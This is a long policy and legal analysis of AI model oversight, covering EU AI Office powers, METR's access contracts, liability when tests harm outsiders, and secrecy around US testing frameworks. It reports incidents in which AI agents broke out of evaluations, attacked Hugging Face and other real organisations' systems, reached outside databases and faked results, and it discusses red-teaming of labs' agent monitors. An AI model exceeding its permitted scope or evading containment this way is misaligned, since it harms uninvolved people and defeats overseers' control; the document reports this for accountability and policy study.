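An amendment in the EU's Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a model from the same company, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. For a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, the Office therefore oversees both the model and the product. For these systems it can also inspect a company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

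### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a separate set of commitments that brings in outside testers before the Office has to demand anything. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's requirements, though they can decline to sign and show compliance by other means. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of official answers to common questions.

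The Code's chapter on safety and security commits developers that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

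After release, signatories should also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing. A sufficiently similar model can be exempt here too.

Both exceptions are sensible, because repeating a full outside evaluation for every small update would waste scarce expertise, and a small developer may struggle to hire anyone qualified. But the developer initially decides whether an exception applies and chooses the evaluator, whereas the Commission makes both decisions under Article 92.

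Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, but the commitment to use outside testers comes from the Code. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that thorough internal testing is enough, though it would have to persuade the Office. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself, which slightly overstates the law.

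### What the Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office, so his date is probably more reliable. One set of questions covered safety, including independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

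The requests followed incidents over the summer in which AI agents escaped from tests. In one, agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. But in November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

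On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen described an investigation as a possible later step, although some coverage called these requests an investigation.

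The Office does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. In November three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They probably knew of no evaluations at that point, since they asked for them as the next stage. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check these. The Commission prefers to keep using informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to turn to formal powers when these fall short.

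### Negotiating for Mythos

The EU has obtained access to models by asking for it. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI tested it, but European authorities had almost no access to it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic but could not test the model.

In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, but Anthropic was slower to offer access to its own. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not tell journalists whether the Commission had asked for access. The Office could not yet have compelled either company, because its powers would not take effect for another three months.

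Late that month Anthropic proposed giving the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. Months of argument over the type and scope of access followed, complicated by American restrictions on foreign users. Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the American government's permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

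The deal came five weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. The threat of a formal request may have helped, as may the easing of the American restrictions in July. Regnier credited "constructive engagement". ENISA has no power under Article 92, so a dangerous result would not by itself trigger any action, but the AI Office could treat it as a reason to open its own evaluation.

Article 92 would probably not have given the EU access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not put that model on the European market. Mythos 5 is a harder case because Anthropic supplied it only to approved organisations. Under the Act, supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, counts as making it available on the market, so even one European customer might have been enough.

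### Objections and replies

The EU's power over models still in testing is disputed. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Some legal experts conclude that the Office has no authority over incidents during internal tests, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the European market, as in the Hugging Face attack.

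That reply is appealing as policy but open to legal challenge. The Act excludes testing "prior to" a model's being placed on the market, and it is unclear whether an escaped agent has been supplied to anyone. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that wording seems meant for planned trials, not accidents. The Office would have a stronger legal case if the developer had already released the same model, or if the Office asked how the company manages the risks of models it does sell.

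Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Even when nobody disputes the timing rule, it may prevent the Office from demanding the model at that point. Unlike many American and British tests, a European evaluation will usually begin after customers have the model, although it can lead to a recall.

Google signed the Code in 2025 but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage companies from offering models in Europe. The implementing regulation partly addresses this concern by imposing duties on experts and limiting disclosure. It cannot remove the risk, because each additional copy of a model's weights creates another chance to steal them. The regulation allows the Commission to reduce this risk by testing on the developer's own computers.

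Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went far beyond the Act. This argument is somewhat persuasive on external evaluators, since Article 55 does not mention them. But Article 92 still applies to companies that refuse to sign, and the Office may need to ask more questions of a developer that has not adopted the Code's methods.

The Commission responds to developers' wariness of regulators by starting with dialogue and holding its formal powers in reserve. This keeps relations friendly, but developers may doubt that the Office will ever use those powers. A first evaluation, limited to a narrow question about a model already on sale, would test the procedure with little burden on either side.

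---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* The section covers confidentiality only through the implementing regulation. The researcher's tool blocked the text of Article 78, with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, so I did not use the copy in the Osborne Clarke document. The Code of Practice's terms, the wording of Article 55, and the Google and Meta positions come from general knowledge, not the supplied pages, and need checking.

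## Private evaluators' contracts, and responsibility when a test harms an outsider

Private evaluators get only the access that a developer agrees to give, because they cannot order a developer to hand over a model as the EU's AI Office can. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity tests, depend on such agreements. So does METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and studies whether people could lose control of them. METR's terms are the clearest example because it has described them at length.

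### How METR gets access

A non-disclosure agreement covered all the work in METR's first pilots, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR had no right or duty to disclose its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that asked readers not to call the pilots audits. Later arrangements required METR to submit certain reports for the developer's review and approval.

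METR got better terms in early 2026, when it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the arrangement. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the model's unedited written reasoning and private information about how the company monitored its agents. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, which then approved what private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a joint public report, which no company had the right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

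The companies kept other protections. Any of them could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved private information for the report, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named took part and dropped out. The companies could also redact their own private information, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced such choices. It stands by its conclusions, but its admission shows that an evaluator can hold back claims even when it has full control of the text.

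Confidentiality also limits what METR's staff may say outside its reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes. METR warns staff against confirming that they lack access to a model, because denying access to some models would reveal that they have access to others. Staff may rely only on public information when they comment on a developer, and they should leave sweeping judgements about developers to official communications.

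Developers have reason to insist on such precautions. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's systems, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It accepts large amounts of free use of their models. Its money comes mostly from donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AISI also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

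Refusing payment removes one way for a developer to influence an evaluator, but the developer can still withhold the next model.

Irregular, by contrast, built environments in which Anthropic tested its own models. Anthropic calls such partners "vendors", which suggests an ordinary paid contract. Such a firm supplies the test, but someone else may judge the model.

Private contracts can give evaluators access that a government lacks. METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic released the model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic to keep the model from AISI at first. METR's staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

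### RUSI's ranking of access by risk

Developers often limit access because they fear theft or leaks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to work out what risks each kind of access carries. They wrote the study for the think tank RUSI, with Google's support. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, drew on 39 experts in all, and sent drafts to participants and other specialists for review. The study covers private evaluators of closed models and leaves out government testers and models that anyone can download.

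The result is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, and that the harm would be much more difficult to cause without it. "Medium" means that the access helps, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. The table lists the high ratings.

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
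|---|---|
| The model's answers to questions | Getting past its safeguards |
| The model's internals, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, to change | Tampering; getting past safeguards; use for real-world harm; access that outlasts permission |
| Settings, such as the developer's standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
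| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Access that outlasts permission |
| Servers and hardware | Stolen logins; access that outlasts permission |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the riskiest kind of access is the power to change a model's internals, and that the least risky kinds are asking it questions and seeing its evaluation results. The table supports the first conclusion well but the second less so, because access to settings has no high rating while the two kinds ranked least risky have one each. Hurel and colleagues base the ratings on published research, reported incidents and the experts' judgement, and call them indicative. A developer could use the ratings as a checklist, but they do not measure how often evaluators cause leaks.

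The study also recommends that contracts protect the developer's intellectual property, require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards, and end access on a fixed date. The evaluator should pass a security check before it starts and report breaches. If it discovers a dangerous capability, it should tell the developer within a set number of hours. In return, the developer could waive liability for research done in good faith. Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to agree on common names for levels of access, develop shared standards for granting and revoking it, and pool information about incidents.

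Despite Google's funding and the presence of developers in the workshops, the paper argues that too little access makes evaluations worse, and it favors protections matched to each risk over a blanket restriction. A more serious weakness is its focus on people who steal or misuse a model and on accidental leaks. It mentions that a model might itself misbehave, but largely sets that possibility aside. In the incidents that came to light two months after publication, the danger came from the models under test, and the victims were outsiders.

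### Testing without a contract

An independent researcher who attacks a chatbot's safeguards from an ordinary account may break the developer's terms of use. The most likely penalty is losing the account. The developer could also sue for breach of contract, or claim that the researcher committed a computer crime.

The criminal risk in the United States is fairly low for someone who only questions a model through their own account. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the second offence means entering areas that are off limits, and does not cover misusing information the person is allowed to obtain. Breaking a rule about how to use a chatbot therefore probably does not violate the Act. A researcher who got into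 another customer's files would face a much greater risk of prosecution. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but a later administration can withdraw that instruction.

British law is stricter. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Parliament wrote the act without a defence for good-faith research, and security researchers have long campaigned for one. It is unsettled whether breaking a chatbot's terms of use makes the access unauthorised.

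A safe harbour is a developer's advance promise not to punish researchers who follow its rules, for example by reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. Researchers need both protections, because a promise not to sue is of little help if they lose the account they need for the study. The promise not to retaliate in the EU's Code of Practice is also a safe harbour. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which Hurel and colleagues describe, vets security researchers and gives them more permissive models, but it covers only cybersecurity.

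A safe harbour protects a researcher only from the company that offers it, not from a prosecutor or another company whose systems the researcher disturbs. Its value also depends on who decides what counts as good faith, and that will usually be the developer unless the promise says otherwise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, pledging to use outside auditors. The two-page accord describes four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensures that they do not get into outside systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls. Fourth, a committee of independent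 directors receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't name an auditor or make clear that the auditor must test a model. A firm could instead assess the controls by reading documents and interviewing staff. METR has used both approaches with Anthropic, reviewing sections of the company's risk reports and attacking its monitoring systems to see what they miss. Attacking the systems is a much harder test of the controls and needs much deeper access.

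The companies have no legal duty to carry out the accord. Trump called it "morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A public promise can still have legal effects, because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would risk such action. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

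Even a carefully written contract between a developer and an auditor would leave out anyone whose computers the developer's models might reach.

### Who had agreed to the 2026 tests

A developer can let an evaluator attack its model, and an evaluator can let the model attack computers that the evaluator owns. Neither can consent for anyone else. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, consent must come from someone entitled to control the computer or data. Three sets of tests in 2026 reached people who had not consented.

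AISI's agreement with the developers worked as intended. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the institute turn off the filters that normally block hacking, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. AISI itself chose to connect the test to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

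The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI told GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to clean up and to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service.

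AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it conceded that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant. Some of these people were outsiders who did not know they were part of a government test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations from, or while using, an environment run by its evaluation partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what it called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Anthropic says neither company knew the models had access. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

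Anthropic started checking its past tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had found all three cases by the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations, but it had still not reached one of them when it published its account on 30 July. The other two had not noticed anything. Irregular began its own investigation.

In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth case, which had occurred in January in a test that the same partner had built. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, so at least six months passed before Anthropic told the organisations affected.

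Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The practices include keeping the model off the internet by default, checking the setup before each evaluation, stating in each prompt what the model may attack, and using a monitor to end any run that goes further. They could easily become contract terms, and by September Anthropic was calling them requirements. They make harm to outsiders less likely but don't settle who pays if it happens.

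The incident that prompted Anthropic's check happened while OpenAI was testing its own agents, without an outside evaluator. The agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not know at the time. Responsibility is simpler in this case because OpenAI can't blame a partner.

### Who investigated

METR was involved in all three investigations. OpenAI asked it and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events happened in that week. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and the two organisations published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

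Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network objected that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) used the comparison to argue for a regulator that could compel companies to turn over evidence.

The one-week limit looked worse after researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, made over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused METR and Redwood any information and why it had provided data from only a limited period. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley also sent 16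 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation.

Anthropic gave METR broader terms. METR may examine records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, whom Anthropic has permitted to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but both sides must consent to an extension. The broader terms are still a clear improvement, because METR can look for incidents that Anthropic has missed.

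AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review its test, but the two had not settled the scope. AISI helps to fund METR, and METR relies on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, so METR has a relationship to protect with each organisation under review. METR promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't remove. That is a sensible safeguard, but a government body with its own budget and the power to demand records would need it less.

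METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then METR had recorded 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

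### Whether anyone committed a crime

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, states that what OpenAI's agents did would have been a felony if a human had done it. Blumenthal wrote that the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime". But a model cannot stand trial, and it is hard to find a person who meets the conditions for the offence.

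An offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires that someone intentionally entered a computer, or knowingly sent something in order to cause damage. An engineer who starts a test believing it is sealed off intends the model to attack only the practice targets. Prosecutors would find it hard to prove that such a mistake was an intentional break-in, and a company is normally guilty only if someone acting for it is. The British act has a similar gap, because it covers people who are reckless about causing damage only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

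AISI's staff knew that their test was connected to the internet, so their legal position is a little weaker than if they had thought it was sealed. But they had provided the connection so that agents could download tools, and they did not expect the agents to act against real people. They therefore probably lacked the knowledge the British act requires.

A tester who saw a model inside a stranger's network and let it continue would have a much weaker defence than one who didn't know. This gives developers and evaluators a strong legal reason to monitor tests as they run and stop them quickly. It also creates a bad incentive, because where guilt depends on knowledge, a tester who doesn't look is safer from prosecution than one who looks and hesitates. A contract that requires live monitoring would help remove that advantage.

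### Who would pay

An organisation harmed by a test can sue without proving a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims claim compensation for violations that cause enough loss, usually at least $5,000 in a year, but it rules out claims for negligent software design. A victim would therefore probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law and show that the developer or evaluator owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions.

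A claimant could use Anthropic's and AISI's own reports to argue the second part, that the harm was foreseeable. Anthropic says it had already seen milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in its models and had published descriptions of them. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Proving the right kind of damage might be harder, because courts in both countries often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness.

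Liability also depends on who the defendant is. AISI is part of the British government, so a claim in Britain would be against the Crown, which an act of 1947 made liable for its employees' negligence. A similar accident at CAISI would come under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for federal employees' negligence but excludes many decisions that involve a policy judgement. The government might argue that the choice of test conditions was such a decision.

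When an evaluator and a developer share the work, their contract may decide how much each finally pays for the harm. Suppose the evaluator leaves a test connected to the internet, the developer tells the model it is offline, and the model does £300,000 of damage to a stranger's systems. An English court allows the claim and assigns 60% of the blame to the evaluator. The victim can collect the full £300,000 from either company, and the one that pays can claim the other's share. If the developer pays, the evaluator owes it £180,000. But if their contract caps what the evaluator owes the developer at £50,000, and the cap covers claims like this one, the developer ends up paying £250,000.

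The cap does not bind the victim, who never agreed to it. But an evaluator that is a small firm or charity may be unable to pay, and the victim would then have to pursue the developer. That is possible only if the developer was also at fault and the victim can identify it, so notification matters as much as the law of negligence. Two of the organisations in the Irregular cases did not know anything had happened until Anthropic told them.

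Developers and evaluators can't get a stranger's consent in advance, but they can agree to notify anyone affected within a fixed number of days, carry insurance and pay for repairs without requiring proof of negligence. Since 1999, English law has allowed the parties to a contract to give an outsider the right to enforce a promise in it, and American courts recognise a similar right when the parties clearly intend it. Anthropic says it worked with the organisations it had reached to repair the damage, but neither its July account nor AISI's report mentions compensation. None of the practices Anthropic now asks of its testers gives victims a right to compensation.

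## Whether the agreements themselves are published

METR has described its terms with developers at length, but the contracts are private, and no general law requires private parties to publish them. When a government signs an access agreement, freedom-of-information law gives the public some claim to see it. The public can read a few agreements in full, many only in summary, and some not at all. Most of those published in full are broad statements of intent. The detailed terms on which American and British testers handle unreleased models are still private.

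The table gives the fullest version of each arrangement known to be public. It includes agreements between governments because these can affect whether one country's testers share access with another's.

| Arrangement | Date | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| UK DSIT with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | February, July and December 2025 | Full texts on GOV.UK |
| UK AISI's testing terms with developers | Testing since November 2023 | No text, only partial descriptions by AISI and the companies |
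| UK AISI and Google DeepMind (research) | December 2025 | Announcements by both sides |
| UK AISI and Microsoft | May 2026 | Announcements by both sides |
| US institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Press release on the 2024 terms |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Press release, which the Commerce Department took down, and Microsoft's announcement |
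| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | July 2026 | No official text, only leaks |
| Australian government and Anthropic | April 2026 | Full text |
| Japan AISI with Anthropic and with OpenAI | October 2025 and May 2026 | Official summaries |
| Korean science ministry and Anthropic; Korea AISI and OpenAI | June 2026 | Anthropic's announcement and news reports |
| Singapore's IMDA and Microsoft | June 2026 | News reports |
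| Canadian government and Cohere | August 2025 | News reports and a mention in a ministerial briefing |
| ENISA's access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | September 2026 | Commission statements and news reports |
| METR with developers | Various | METR's descriptions |
| US and UK governments, on AI testing | April 2024 | At least an official description of the main terms |
| US and UK governments, on technology | September 2025 | Full text |
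| UK and Australian governments | May 2026 | Australian overview |

### Texts and summaries

Anyone can read the full text of DSIT's three memoranda on GOV.UK, the British government's website. But AISI's access to models began well before the first memorandum, and no document setting out the working terms of that testing is public.

AISI announced its narrower research memorandum with Google DeepMind without including the text, so the public cannot read the terms on which AISI and the company will publish safety research. The public can read what the government and the company agreed about England's national curriculum.

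Even an accurate summary can leave readers unsure what the parties agreed. For example, Japan's summaries of its two memoranda don't mention access to models, but readers can't tell whether the memoranda themselves do. The full text of Australia's memorandum with Anthropic is public, so readers can check whether it covers access.

Australia was less open about its memorandum with Britain. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) gives three aims: sharing information and good practice on testing, doing joint research, and supporting an international network of AI testing bodies. It does not cover how long the memorandum lasts, or whether the British institute may tell the Australian one what it learns from a company's model. Whether it may do so could matter a good deal to a developer that has given the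 British institute a model in confidence.

### The announcement that the Commerce Department removed

NIST's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, as the Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026.

The agency's press release on the May 2026 agreements disappeared within a week. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, the link led to an error page on 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's site. Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters. Transformer wrote that summer that the Commerce Department had removed the material without explanation.

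The removal hid very little, because copies of the NIST page survive and news outlets had already reported its main points. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), for example, covered the testing in classified settings. Transformer's sources said that CAISI was still testing models, so the removal doesn't show that the agreements had ended. But it does show how easily a press release can disappear from the public record, since a few changes to a website took down the only official American account of what the three companies had agreed to.

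Federal spending databases are unlikely to include these agreements, because they record contracts and grants that involve public money, and developers appear to supply their models without charge.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

Executive Order 14409 makes the benchmark for choosing covered models classified, but not the voluntary framework for early access to them. The order also doesn't require anyone to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* pointed out. An official confirmed in early August that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

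On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Before the meeting, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. However, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reported that the White House had shared a draft and companies had sent back edits. Both accounts could be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the finished version.

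Axios also reported that the White House did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. This is a strange basis for a voluntary scheme, because a company without the text can't ask its lawyers to check it and can't cite it if officials later demand more than the framework allows.

Leaks have revealed some of the contents. Several people briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* has the fullest account. During the review, the models would sit in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies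 to submit models close to their planned release versions. The final text had no process for reporting incidents to the public. All of this comes from anonymous sources, most of whom presumably could not keep a copy to check against.

Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. On 9 September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

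### The request for the framework

The first request with a known outcome came from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. On 7 August it asked the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme. ONCD is part of the president's executive office but, according to the group, counts as an agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The president's closest advisers do not, so a request addressed to them would have failed at once.

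Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, after the agencies had produced nothing. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official who told Axios that "just because things are unclassified", the administration was not going to "broadcast them to everyone". The group said it wanted only the rules and the terms of participation, not the classified benchmark. It also asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up the release, arguing that developers launch new models every few weeks and that each launch goes through a process outsiders cannot see.

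In mid-September the two sides filed a report with the court that narrowed the request to four categories of record. On 30 October ONCD replied for all four bodies and refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described the refusal as coming despite the September agreement, though agreeing on what to search for does not usually commit an agency to release what it finds.

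The reply came with an index of the withheld records, which an agency must normally provide when it defends a refusal in court. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report from a small website about AI, describes 30 records with 60 pages in total:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. ONCD withheld it as classified, as protected by another statute and as privileged.
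- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. ONCD withheld it as privileged.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model early. ONCD withheld them as classified, as protected by another statute and as confidential business information.

The index adds a little to what the public knew. The messages about partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was approving companies' early customers five weeks before it finished the framework. ONCD matched the draft order to the request for the framework's legal authority. If it has nothing better than a draft, the agencies may never have written a separate legal justification for the finished scheme, although they could have relied on advice that the search did not cover. The group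 had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the index lists none.

The text was still secret as of Bot Mutiny's report on 6 November. The court does not appear to have ruled on the exemptions since, and there has been no news of a release.

### Whether the refusal would survive in court

FOIA gives anyone a right to federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions, and the agency has to justify any refusal to a judge. ONCD relies on four of them, some much stronger than others.

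The government's best argument is the exemption for classified material. Judges usually defer to officials who explain in a sworn statement why a disclosure would damage national security, and ONCD has claimed that disclosure would cause "grave damage to national security". However, the White House official's remark in August implies that the framework was unclassified at the time. An agency may classify a record after someone requests it, but the standing rules require a senior official's personal involvement and a decision on each document. The government would also have to explain how it could show classified text to company employees, though some of them may hold security clearances. Still, an anonymous remark to a reporter would not bind the government, and a careful sworn statement could deal with both problems.

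The next exemption ONCD relies on covers records that another statute keeps secret. That statute must either leave agencies no discretion over withholding or set clear criteria for it. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted, marking those on which courts disagree. ONCD cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that outsiders share with the government. A rulebook that the government wrote itself doesn't easily fit that description. A developer's customer list did come from outside, but it isn't obviously a threat indicator.

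In intelligence cases, this exemption often succeeds alongside the one for classified material. In a 2025 ruling summarised by the Department of Justice, a judge found that both exemptions depended on whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. A description of how a company hands over a model is very different from an intelligence source, but a passage that revealed the NSA's thresholds would be much closer to one.

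The exemption for confidential business information covers only what an agency has obtained from someone outside the government. ONCD uses it to withhold the trusted partners' names because it derived them from companies' confidential customer lists. ONCD's claim is fairly strong, since few companies publish their customer lists. But in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled against the Federal Reserve when it tried to withhold the names of banks that had received its emergency loans. The court reasoned that the central bank's own lending decisions were not information obtained from the banks. Protect Democracy could argue that approving a trusted partner is likewise a government decision. The Justice Department would reply that the name itself came from the developer.

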